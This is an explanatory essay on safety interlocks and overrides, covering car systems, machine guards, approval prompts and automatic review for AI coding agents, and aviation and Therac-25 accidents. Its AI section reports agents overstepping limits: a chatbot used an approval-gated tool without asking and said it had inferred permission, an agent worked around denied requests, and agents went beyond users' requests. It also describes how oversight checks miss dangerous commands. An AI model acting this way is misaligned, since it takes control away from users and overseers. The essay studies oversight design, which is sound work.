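The 1974 ignition interlock would have failed any nuisance test. It acted before the car had moved, when the danger was still remote, and someone who started the car three times a day would have met it about 1,100 times a year. By contrast, Auto GCAS has made roughly one save per 400 aircraft-years on the F-16, assuming 12 saves in about eight years on some 600 aircraft.

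The car's interlock also made errors that drivers could see. Its seat sensors could mistake a heavy bag of groceries or a dog for an unbelted passenger, and then the car would not start. Even when the interlock worked, drivers noticed no benefit, since almost every trip would have ended safely without a belt. By contrast, a pilot whom Auto GCAS has rescued can watch a recording of the rescue.

Congress ended the interlock requirement in October 1974, little more than a year after it began. The same law barred the road safety agency from requiring a seat-belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds, so the backlash against the interlock also weakened a milder protection. Early counts of belted drivers, taken alone, would have supported keeping the interlock.

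### Lane assistance

A *lane departure warning* beeps or vibrates when the car drifts out of its lane with no turn signal on. *Lane departure prevention* also nudges the car back by steering slightly or braking lightly on one side. *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found these systems switched off in nearly half of the cars that had them.

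In 2023, observers for Cox, Reagan and Cicchino's *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (2024) checked the settings of 2,384 cars from six manufacturers that owners had brought in for service at ten dealerships around Washington, DC. The researchers included only systems that keep the driver's last setting, because a system that turns itself back on at every start would look more popular than it is.

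| System | Share switched on |
|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | 93% |
| Lane warning or prevention | 87% (56% to 99%, depending on the manufacturer) |
| Visual speed warning | 70% |
| Audible speed warning, where available | 14% |

In a similar 2016 study, the figure for lane systems was 51 percent. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) attributes the rise partly to better designs, which Cox describes as "a little harder to turn off and a lot less annoying." More cars now vibrate the steering wheel or seat instead of beeping, and nearly all can steer as well as warn. Many manufacturers have also moved the off switch from a button to a settings menu.

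An observer in a service bay can't tell a driver who likes the steering nudge from one who can't find the menu to turn it off. Some of the increase from 51 to 87 percent may therefore reflect drivers having less control over the system, but the study can't show how much. Its sample also leaves out drivers who use independent garages, who may be less willing to tolerate such systems.

Cox and colleagues cite earlier research in which the lane systems that drivers used most intervened significantly earlier than the less popular ones and prevented more drifts. This complicates the lesson from Auto GCAS, because it suggests that users don't always want late intervention. A pilot may have a good reason to be near the ground, but a driver seldom has a reason to drift over a line without signalling. The lane system's correction is also small, whereas a 5 g pull-up is violent. The research compared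 different manufacturers' systems, though, so something other than timing could explain why some were more popular.

Lane systems have had a modest effect on crashes. Cox and colleagues report that lane warnings are associated with 3 to 11 percent fewer lane-departure crashes, with slightly higher estimates for prevention systems. Automatic braking combined with forward collision warnings reduces the risk of rear-end crashes by up to half. This gap is partly due to drivers switching lane systems off. IIHS also attributes it to physically incapacitated drivers, who made up 34 percent of the drivers in a study of 631 lane-drift crashes. Incapacitation also made the F-16's warnings ineffective.

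Cautious drivers may be more likely to leave a safety system on, so comparing their crash records with those of drivers who turn it off would not reliably show how well it works. Comparing cars with and without the system reduces this problem, but some drivers of the equipped cars will have turned it off. The comparison therefore measures the effect of installing the system, which may be much smaller than the effect if everyone kept it on.

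### What drivers say and what they do

Surveys give a less reliable picture of use. *Use, perceptions, and benefits of automotive technologies among aging drivers*, a review, describes a survey in which 69 percent of 301 owners said they always used their lane departure warning. Among 184 owners of cars with lane departure prevention, only 15 percent always had it on. This system was off at the start of every trip, and 22 percent of the owners did not know they had it, which may explain why the result seems to contradict the later finding that drivers prefer prevention.

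Speed warnings show a similar gap. In a survey that Cox and colleagues cite, over 60 percent of drivers said they would be open to keeping an audible speed alert on, but observers found the alert on in only 14 percent of the cars that offered one. Drivers may have overestimated their patience, or they may never have changed the original setting, so the low figure doesn't show that the other drivers tried the sound and rejected it. IIHS recommends delivering cars with speed warnings already on.

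Drivers who used the audible alert tended to set it to sound further above the speed limit than drivers who used only the visual alert set theirs, in effect choosing how much nuisance to accept. IIHS suggests setting the margin as a percentage of the limit, which would keep it small on residential streets. A 10 percent margin, for example, is 2.5 mph in a 25 mph zone and 7 mph on a 70 mph road.

### Europe's speed assistance rule

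The European Union has set the default by law. Its 2019 General Safety Regulation has required *intelligent speed assistance* in every new car since July 2024. The car finds the speed limit with a camera, a map or both, and responds when the driver exceeds it. Manufacturers can choose a warning that escalates to sound or vibration, an accelerator pedal that pushes back, or a system that slows the car automatically.

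The regulation requires that drivers always be able to go faster than the system advises, so a parent rushing a child to hospital can press through the resistance. Drivers can also switch the system off without tampering with the car, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

The automatic reset keeps a driver who was annoyed once from losing the protection for years. But a driver who dislikes the system has to switch it off on every trip, and that kind of repeated burden turned people against the ignition interlock. Misread signs would add to the annoyance. Researchers would need records of individual trips to measure how many drivers switch the system off, because to observers at a dealership every car would look as if its owner had left it on.

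Cox and colleagues cite a projection that widespread use of audible speed warnings would reduce fatal crashes by about 5 percent. That potential benefit is large enough to justify some annoyance, but it depends on drivers leaving the sound on.

### Machine guards in factories

Factory workers also bypass protections that get in the way of their work. A survey published in 2006 by HVBG, then the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers, estimated that people had bypassed about 37 percent of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or from time to time. The estimate comes from reports by people in the industry, not inspections of a random sample of machines, so the exact rate is less certain than the finding that bypassing was common.

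Workers usually defeat interlocks for practical reasons. A door interlock that stops the machine whenever the door opens causes no trouble during normal production. But a worker who is setting up a new part, looking for a fault or clearing a jam may need to watch the tool move from close by. If the machine has no way to allow that with the interlock working, the worker has to defeat the interlock or leave the job undone. A supervisor who wants the machine running again may deliberately overlook the bypass.

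Under ISO 14119, the standard on interlocks for machine guards, designers therefore start by looking for motives to defeat the interlock. They check whether defeating it would make any task easier or faster in each operating mode. If it would, the first remedy is to change the machine, for example by adding a set-up mode that lets the tool move slowly with the door open while the worker holds down a button. Where a motive remains, designers make tampering harder by hiding the switch or using a coded one that a loose magnet or spare key cannot operate.

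The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation sets similar legal requirements. Guards must be hard to bypass but block the view of the work as little as possible. Where possible, they must let people change tools and do maintenance without removing the guard or disabling the protection. The German survey is too old to show whether these requirements reduce tampering. Finding out would take a new survey comparing tampering on machines with and without a usable set-up mode, preferably by inspectors who examine the switches directly.

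## Usage records and tests of AI agents that ask for permission

Software developers also find ways around protections that interrupt their work. Many of them use a *coding agent*, a program in which a language model carries out a task by editing files and running commands on the developer's computer. A wrong command can destroy weeks of work or publish a password, so before running a command, the agent displays it and waits for the user to allow or deny it. This *approval prompt* is an interlock that requires the user's consent. It corresponds to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

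When an agent asks permission before running each command, the user has full control only if they read and understand what they approve. A busy developer may face hundreds of these prompts a day, and after enough harmless ones, people tend to stop reading them. This is called *approval fatigue*, and it resembles the way doctors click past hospital alerts.

### Approving commands and rejecting plans

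*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission prompts. Anthropic thinks this suggests that many people click by reflex. The rate alone doesn't show this, because most commands are harmless and even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer, which can't get tired, approves about 99 percent of the requests it receives.

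Users' settings are better evidence of fatigue. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had run the agent in a mode that skips the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode without prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and linked 80 to automatic approval and 31 to prompts that gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt may name a script without showing what it will do to the files.

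Claude Code can also present a plan for the user to approve, and users reject 39 percent of plans. The two figures don't measure the same thing, since users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they see a danger. But users change what Claude Code does far more often when they review a plan, so they exercise more control there.

Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, counts plans among the most informative things an agent can show. Most prompts in actual products show only a raw command on one line.

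### A test with planted commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command actually ran. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of an automated check on the same commands. Its totals imply this split:

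| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected the command** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and the check caught 89 percent. Using both would have caught only six more commands than using the check alone.

Testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. That drop is consistent with approval fatigue. But fatigue during the session can't explain why five in six testers approved a clearly dangerous command near the start. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their normal work, or not understood the command.

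The testers also had little to lose, because they worked in an environment set up for the study and not on their own projects. A developer whose own database was at risk would probably read more carefully, so the 13.6 percent may be too low for real work. Real users would still have to do far better than the testers to match the check.

Anthropic also doesn't report how often the check blocked harmless actions in this test, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* does report this for an earlier version of the check, which blocked only 0.4 percent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 actions from the company's own staff. That version also missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

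Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. A model classified 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions as containing a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of the sessions with the automated check. Using real sessions avoids the artificial setting of a test, but users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their projects and habits. The comparison also leaves out sessions that the system didn't flag.

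### How experienced users supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people supervise an agent differently as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and this rose to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

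Anthropic suggests that people stop approving each step and start watching for trouble. This is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions may have been more confident from the start and may attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32 percent), and another 17 percent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90 percent of turns uninterrupted.

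An interruption also works only if the user is watching and the damage isn't already done. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) likewise argues that a prompt shown after an irreversible action only notifies the user and gives them no control over it.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a similar mix of habits in *Let the Agent Do It?*, an independent study based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 others. Among those who answered the questions about supervision, 69 percent said they interrupted or redirected agents, about half set limits in advance, and 40 percent sometimes let an agent run with little monitoring. Nearly half said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved by default.

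These are self-reports from volunteers, who may care more about permissions than most people do and may overrate how careful they are. One interviewee said that with three hours left before a deadline, they would only test whether the agent's work ran, without reading it, before delivering it. Salerno and colleagues warn against software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals, because those approvals may reflect only fatigue or haste.

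In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent as it used websites with manipulative designs. They were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks, but supervision took more mental effort and made them feel less in control. They were frustrated partly because the agent chose between several valid options without consulting them.

### Automatic review as the default

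On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. In October, it announced the same default for most of its other apps.

Under this arrangement, routine actions proceed without a prompt. The check blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand. In one case inside Anthropic, a user wanted read-only access to billing records, and the check blocked the agent when it tried to assign a role with full administrative control.

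OpenAI had released a similar system for its coding agent, Codex, in April. Codex works inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area where it can act freely, and a separate agent reviews any action that would cross the boundary. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside the company, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720, but the reviewer approved 713 and rejected seven. In four of those seven cases Codex found a safer way to continue, and in three it stopped to ask the user.

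Like Auto GCAS, both systems are designed to interfere rarely so that users will accept them. But the fighter's software checks for one danger that engineers can calculate, whereas these reviewers have to judge what the user meant. Trębacz and colleagues state that their system does not guarantee security.

### Who decides now

The developer Simon Willison agrees that automatic review is safer than constant prompts. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that the check still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, which is fair because Anthropic sells the agent and advertises that the new mode lets it work for longer. Willison would rather limit the data and tools an agent can reach, so that a mistake can't do much harm.

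With prompts, the user decided about each command, however carelessly. Under the new default, a model usually decides, using standard rules that Anthropic wrote. Users can add rules or switch the mode off, but while it is on, the software ignores any permission they have set that would allow almost any command. This closes a safety gap, since many people wrote such permissions only to stop the prompts, but it also overrides users who meant to give the agent that much freedom.

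Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The products tended either to prompt the user constantly or to rely on automatic decisions that the user could hardly see or influence. When the researchers set a tool to "Needs approval" in Anthropic's chatbot, the chatbot sometimes used the tool without asking. For example, it created an email draft and later responded that it had inferred permission from the request. Only blocking the tool entirely prevented this.

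The setting was labeled as leaving the decision to users, but it didn't give them full control. Many users would still be glad not to confirm an email draft, since it is harmless. Codex did better at giving users control, because its automatic review was a visible setting that they could switch off.

Refusing a request can also be ambiguous. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a user who had denied an agent several requests. The agent then stopped asking but carried on with the task in another way, and the user couldn't tell whether it still respected the limits. A user who clicks "deny" may be rejecting one command and open to an alternative, or may object to the whole approach. Salerno and colleagues recommend a separate option for each. Automatic review has the same problem whenever an agent responds to a block by looking for another route.

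Anthropic still advises people to review an agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. In an earlier article, it called automatic review "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. The advice makes sense if people read more carefully when prompts are rare and the stakes are real. Anthropic's test did not vary how often prompts appeared or whether the stakes were real, and its testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start.

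### Steps that the user takes over

Many products now treat actions differently depending on their consequences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how an earlier OpenAI agent, Operator, asked for confirmation before actions with real effects, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declined the riskiest tasks.

Google's browser agent adds a stronger option, making the user perform the step. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* explains that the user reviews a plan before starting the task. The agent may ask the user to take over to make a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. It aims to ask for confirmation before sending messages or submitting forms, and the user can stop it or take over at any time. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*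 (Parker, 2025) adds that the agent needs permission to sign in with a saved password and never gets direct access to the password. A separate model also checks each action against the user's goal, and the agent can return control to the user after repeated failures.

OpenAI used a similar handover in a product it has since replaced. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the agent paused at a login page and the user took over the browser. The agent took no screenshots until the user gave control back.

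A handover takes more attention than a prompt. Someone who has to enter the payment details is probably more likely to notice the amount than someone who only clicks "allow". The autopilot experiment also suggests that people feel more responsible for a result when they do more of the work. Handovers would become tiresome if the agent asked for them often, so they suit rare steps with serious consequences.

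Google's page also says that users are responsible for the agent's actions, including mistakes and unexpected purchases. Yet it warns that the agent might complete a purchase without permission. A user blamed for a purchase they had no chance to refuse would be close to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

Making actions reversible reduces the need to interrupt the user. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs and a recycle bin to permanent changes. Salerno and colleagues want prompts to show whether the user can undo an action, with stronger warnings only for actions the user can't undo. Undo lets users correct mistakes they didn't predict, if they notice them in time.

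### Limits set in advance

If people are bad at judging a hundred separate commands, it seems better to let them set a few rules beforehand. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

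One group approved every action. For a second group, a model approved eight actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Automatic review | Rules set in advance |
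|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Time spent on decisions, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The group with rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, although only the difference from the first group stayed significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This was mainly because of the rules people chose. Of 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which left each decision for later, and participants then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked every unrequested action in that category without blocking anything useful, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. Participants in all three groups reported high control, so their ratings did not show that the rules were protecting them less well.

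The experiment has limits. Yan assigned some later participants only to the rules group, though excluding them gave a similar result. The categories were also broad. Choosing "never" for spending would have blocked the ride the participant needed, so "ask" was a reasonable answer. Some of the unrequested actions were also fairly welcome. In the first group, 88 percent let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, while only 21 percent let it post publicly that they were travelling.

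People in the first group blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did, though both groups approved actions one at a time. The first group read descriptions in plain language, saw only 18 prompts and met an unrequested action every few minutes at most. This suggests that approving single actions can work when prompts are few and clear, as they seldom are with a coding agent.

People might be more willing to set lasting rules if those rules were narrower. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts. The paper's system ties each such permission to a stated boundary, so a hasty click permits less. Yan suggests that after several similar decisions, the software could propose a rule for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one particular person. Users also need to be able to withdraw a permission. Michael and Roesner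 found that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, offered no way to revoke access to a folder within an old session.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that a person who approves a general plan can't catch an error in the details of a single command. Checkpoints during the task can help. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, when an early mistake may already have ruined the work that followed.

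Suppose an agent tidying a company's files is about to delete a folder that the user wants to keep. If the agent asks about every command, the request to delete the folder might come after 60 harmless ones, and at that stage about 19 in 20 of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. If the user reviews a plan first, they can strike out the deletion, as long as the plan mentions it. If the user has barred the agent from changing that folder, and the software enforces the limit, the deletion fails even if nobody is paying attention. Setting that one limit gives the user more control over the folder than 60 approvals would. But when they do want to delete something in the folder, they have to lift the limit or delete it themselves.

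## Accident reports on limits, overrides and who has the last word

A user who has barred a coding agent from a folder can lift that limit at any time, but airline pilots cannot lift some of the limits on their controls and may have only seconds to act in an emergency. Accident reports are the best source on what happens in those seconds, because flight recorders store both the pilots' commands and the aircraft's response.

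### Flight envelope protection

A *flight envelope* is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft stays controllable and structurally sound. *Flight envelope protection* is software that keeps the aircraft inside that range. It relies on *fly-by-wire* controls, in which computers read the pilot's inputs and send electrical signals to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. Airbus introduced envelope protection on the A320 in 1988 and made it standard on later models.

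The computers limit the aircraft's speed, how far it can bank, and how steeply its nose can point up or down. They also limit its angle of attack and load factor. The *angle of attack* is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it gets too large, air stops flowing smoothly over the wing and the aircraft stalls. The *load factor* is the lift divided by the aircraft's weight. It is 1 g in level flight and rises when the pilot pulls the nose up.

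Airbus airliners have hard limits. According to Aviation Today, pilots cannot exceed 2.5 g however hard they pull, even though a 50 percent safety margin means the structure should withstand about 3.8 g. The Boeing 777 has soft limits. Near a limit, its pilots get warnings and the controls become heavier, but the pilots can still exceed the limit by using extra force. A guarded switch also gives them direct control of the aircraft. Airbus pilots have no single switch that does this.

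Airbus's hard limits survive any single failure in the normal operating mode, called *normal law*, but several failures together can remove some or all of them. Air France Flight 447 had lost its stall protection in this way before its pilots stalled it. Airways Magazine describes the backup modes, one of which, *direct law*, has no protections at all.

### Whether pilots should be able to pull harder

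Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who worked on aircraft development for the Air Line Pilots Association, wanted pilots to be able to override the load limit. He accepted that a load above 3.8 g might damage an aircraft, but pointed out that its structure "is more severely compromised by terrain impact." He proposed a button on the control stick that would allow another half g with each press, up to 3.5 g.

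Supporters of soft limits cite a China Airlines Boeing 747SP that lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet in February 1985. *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how the autopilot compensated by turning the control wheel left until it reached the autopilot's limit. The captain never used the rudder. When he switched the autopilot off, the aircraft rolled over and dived into cloud, and he regained control only at about 9,500 feet. The recorder showed peaks of 4.8 and 5.1 g. The loads tore off large parts of the tailplane, but the aircraft landed safely, with two of the 274 people on board seriously injured.

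The landing shows that an airliner can survive twice Airbus's load limit, but not that the crew needed to pull that hard. The load peaked at 5.1 g at about 19,000 feet, and the NTSB did not conclude that a gentler pull would have failed. The 747SP also had no fly-by-wire limits, so the case can't show whether a soft limit works better than a hard one. The board blamed the captain for failing to monitor his instruments and relying too much on the autopilot.

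John Lauber, then head of Airbus's safety office in Washington, argued that an Airbus would not have got into that dive, because as the speed fell its software would have stopped holding altitude and let the aircraft descend to regain speed. He also opposed Rogers's button. He said that pilots would need training to use it, that there were no data to base the training on, and that another half g could turn the start of a stall into a full one.

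His main argument for hard limits was that they let pilots respond faster. An Airbus pilot who sees the ground ahead can pull the stick all the way back at once, without worrying about stalling or breaking the aircraft. The software then finds the best angle of attack, retracts the speed brakes and applies take-off thrust. A pilot without such protection has to pull more carefully.

A rough calculation can compare the two arguments. If an aircraft dives at an angle θ and a constant speed v, and the pilot pulls up at a load factor n, the height it loses before levelling out is

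(v²/g) × ln[(n − cos θ)/(n − 1)],

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The table applies this to a 20-degree dive at 150 metres per second, or about 290 knots.

| Load factor | Height lost in the pull-up |
|---|---|
| 2.5 g (Airbus's limit) | 90 m |
| 3 g (one press of Rogers's button) | 68 m |
| 3.5 g (two presses) | 55 m |

Pulling 3.5 g instead of 2.5 g saves about 36 metres (roughly 120 feet). That could matter, since Aviation Today reports that the difference between survival and death in most such crashes is about 100 feet. But the aircraft descends 51 metres for every second before the pilot pulls, so if the hard limit lets pilots pull 0.7 seconds sooner, it saves as much height as the extra g would. None of the sources here measures whether pilots pull sooner with a hard limit.

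The extra g is also available only at high speed. A wing's maximum lift grows with the square of the speed, so below about 1.6 times its stall speed, an aircraft stalls before it can reach 2.5 g. A designer could therefore keep the stall limit hard and make only the load limit soft. This would answer Lauber's worry about stalls but would not remove the danger of structural failure. NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004) describes an older Airbus model, an A300-600, that lost its tail fin in flight and crashed in New York in 2001. The safety issues in the report include pilots' use of the rudder pedals at high speed.

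Airbus reports that accidents from loss of control in flight have fallen by 89 percent on the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection. This supports having some protection, although newer aircraft also differ from older ones in other ways. It doesn't show that hard limits are better than soft ones, because Airbus lists the Boeing 777 and 787, which have soft limits, among the protected aircraft.

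### The Hudson River landing

In January 2009, a US Airways A320 hit a flock of geese after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport and lost thrust in both engines. The captain landed on the Hudson River, and everyone survived. Both sides of the debate over who should have the last word can find support in this landing.

In its 2010 report, the NTSB credited the captain with starting the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, before the checklist told him to. This kept the aircraft in normal law, with its stall protection working. But he was flying more slowly than he intended, and the protection became active about 150 feet above the water. In the last 50 feet, he pulled the stick all the way back to raise the nose and soften the landing, but the software reduced the effect of his command. The aircraft hit the water at an angle of attack of 13 to 14 degrees, below the maximum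 of 17.5 degrees for its weight and flap setting.

So the protection withheld about 3.5 degrees that the wing could still have used. FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the US aviation regulator's page on the accident, says the protection "inhibited the flare", the raising of the nose just before touchdown. The NTSB was more careful, finding that the aircraft had performed as designed and that the protection let the captain pull fully back without risking a stall. It attributed the difficulty in raising the nose, and the damage to the fuselage, partly to the low speed. FAA's *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings* (2025) lists the captain's workload and stress among the reasons for that low speed.

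With a soft limit, the captain could have used the remaining 3.5 degrees, but he would have had only seconds to judge by feel where they ended. A stall just above the water could have been much worse than a hard landing. Even in a simulator, pilots who expected the engine failure achieved the recommended touchdown conditions only once in 12 attempts. On balance, the landing seems to support the hard limit, though it also shows that the limit has a drawback.

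The captain also had little chance of noticing what the software was doing. A strip on the speed display showed that the protection was active, but he was looking for a place to land. The aircraft had a spoken low-speed warning, but ground-proximity alerts took priority over it and sounded 15 times in the last 300 feet. Airbus's training did not explain that the protection could weaken a pilot's command. The NTSB recommended adding this to the training but did not ask for an override.

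### The 737 MAX

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up at high angles of attack. When a sensor showed a high angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Like Airbus's software, it acted automatically to keep the aircraft away from a dangerous angle, but it did not set a limit as that software does.

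On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The captain countered it with the trim switches on his control wheel, which move the stabilizer electrically, and then handed control to the first officer, who did not counter it enough. The force on the control column reached 103 pounds, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. The crash killed all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a larger sensor error set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

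Official reports describe several separate faults, which need different remedies.

MCAS acted on a single sensor. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) lists this among the nine contributing factors that Indonesian investigators identified. The aircraft had a second sensor, and comparing the two would have exposed the error. The 737 MAX could warn pilots that the sensors disagreed, but only if it had an optional indicator, which the Lion Air aircraft lacked. Maintenance also contributed. Engineers had replaced the left sensor the day before the crash, and investigators could not confirm that the required test had been successful.

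MCAS also activated repeatedly. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that pilots could stop or reverse it at any time with their trim switches, but it started again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a high angle. The captain of Flight 610 overrode it many times, but it kept restarting.

Boeing did not tell pilots about MCAS. The Indonesian investigators found no mention of it in the flight crew's manuals or training. According to a report by the US House Transportation Committee, Boeing planned to downplay MCAS and rejected an indicator light for it.

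The lasting override was hard to use in time. Two cutout switches in the cockpit disconnected the stabilizer's electric motor, but pilots first had to recognise the problem as a runaway stabilizer. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing followed official guidance in assuming pilots would respond within three seconds. Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabilizer, without the other alarms that a faulty sensor causes. On the real flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and messages appeared about conflicting speeds and altitudes. The Lion Air pilots were still working through a checklist for unreliable airspeed when they lost control.

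The cutout switches also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim, so the pilots had to move the stabilizer with a hand-turned wheel. The Ethiopian crew apparently used the switches while the nose was still trimmed down, so they had to keep pulling hard to stay level. About half a minute before the crash, the recorder showed two brief electric trim commands, which suggests that someone had turned the motor back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

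Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that these pilots were aware of the instructions Boeing had issued after the first crash, which told pilots to raise the nose with electric trim and then, if necessary, use the cutout switches. The NTSB argued that following the procedure correctly would have reduced the forces on the controls. But an override is poor if it works well only when a pilot takes two steps in the right order while alarms are going off. Telling pilots about MCAS was therefore necessary but not enough. Comparing the two sensors would probably have prevented both crashes.

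### The Therac-25

The override on the Therac-25 was too easy to use, whereas the one on the 737 MAX was too hard. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, relied on software in place of some hardware interlocks. When the software detected certain faults, it paused the treatment and displayed a short message. The operator could resume by pressing P for "proceed", and the machine required a full restart only after five pauses.

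Leveson and Turner describe an accident with a radiation therapy machine at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985. The machine stopped after five seconds and indicated that it had delivered no dose. The operator pressed P to proceed, as was normal practice, and did so three more times when the machine stopped again. The patient received a massive overdose. At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the following year, the screen showed "Malfunction 54", and the operator had no way to know that this meant danger. She pressed P, and the patient received a second burst of radiation.

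The operators learned to dismiss the machine's messages because it stopped often for harmless reasons and most of the messages had nothing to do with patient safety. Developers with approval fatigue treat a coding agent's prompts in much the same way. The operators also got little feedback from the injuries. At a hospital in Yakima, Washington, a woman developed striped reddening of the skin after a treatment, but staff continued to treat her with the machine. The hospital recognised the malfunction only after later accidents.

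No operator has a good reason to give a patient a massive overdose, so an independent hard limit would not have taken away any useful control. The pause key was a sensible override for minor faults, but it worked the same way for a dangerous one. Leveson later warned that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them, so the backups may not be independent.

According to Leveson and Turner, most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as leaving out a condition that the software should handle, rather than from coding errors like those in the Therac-25. MCAS, for example, moved the stabilizer as Boeing had specified, but the specification did not require it to check one sensor against the other.

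### What a usable override needs

Together, these cases suggest five conditions.

1. *The user knows that the protection exists*, and whether it is currently working. The Lion Air pilots had never heard of MCAS. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 needed to understand that their stall protection had gone.
2. *The user can see it act*, and can tell why. A control column that shakes for the wrong reason, or a message such as "Malfunction 54", doesn't provide this.
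3. *The user has time* to recognise the problem and respond, including when other alarms are sounding.
4. *The user can apply the override, and it lasts.* It should also leave the user's other controls working, unlike the 737 MAX's cutout switches.
5. *The user does not apply it by routine.* This requires the protection to act rarely without good reason, and the override to take some deliberate effort.

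The table compares the cases with these conditions. It leaves out the China Airlines 747SP, which had no comparable limit to override.

| | Knew about it | Saw it act | Had time | Could apply a lasting override | Did not use it by routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hudson landing** | Yes, but not its effect on the stick | Probably not | Hardly | No single switch existed | Does not apply |
| **Lion Air, the flight before the crash** | No | Yes, the crew noticed the automatic trim | Yes | Yes, with the cutout switches | Yes |
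| **Lion Air Flight 610** | No | Only its effects | About six minutes, with many distractions | Switches existed, but the crew did not identify the problem | No, the captain countered each push without stopping the cause |
| **Ethiopian Flight 302** | Yes, from Boeing's instructions | Partly | Little | Only with heavy controls | Yes |
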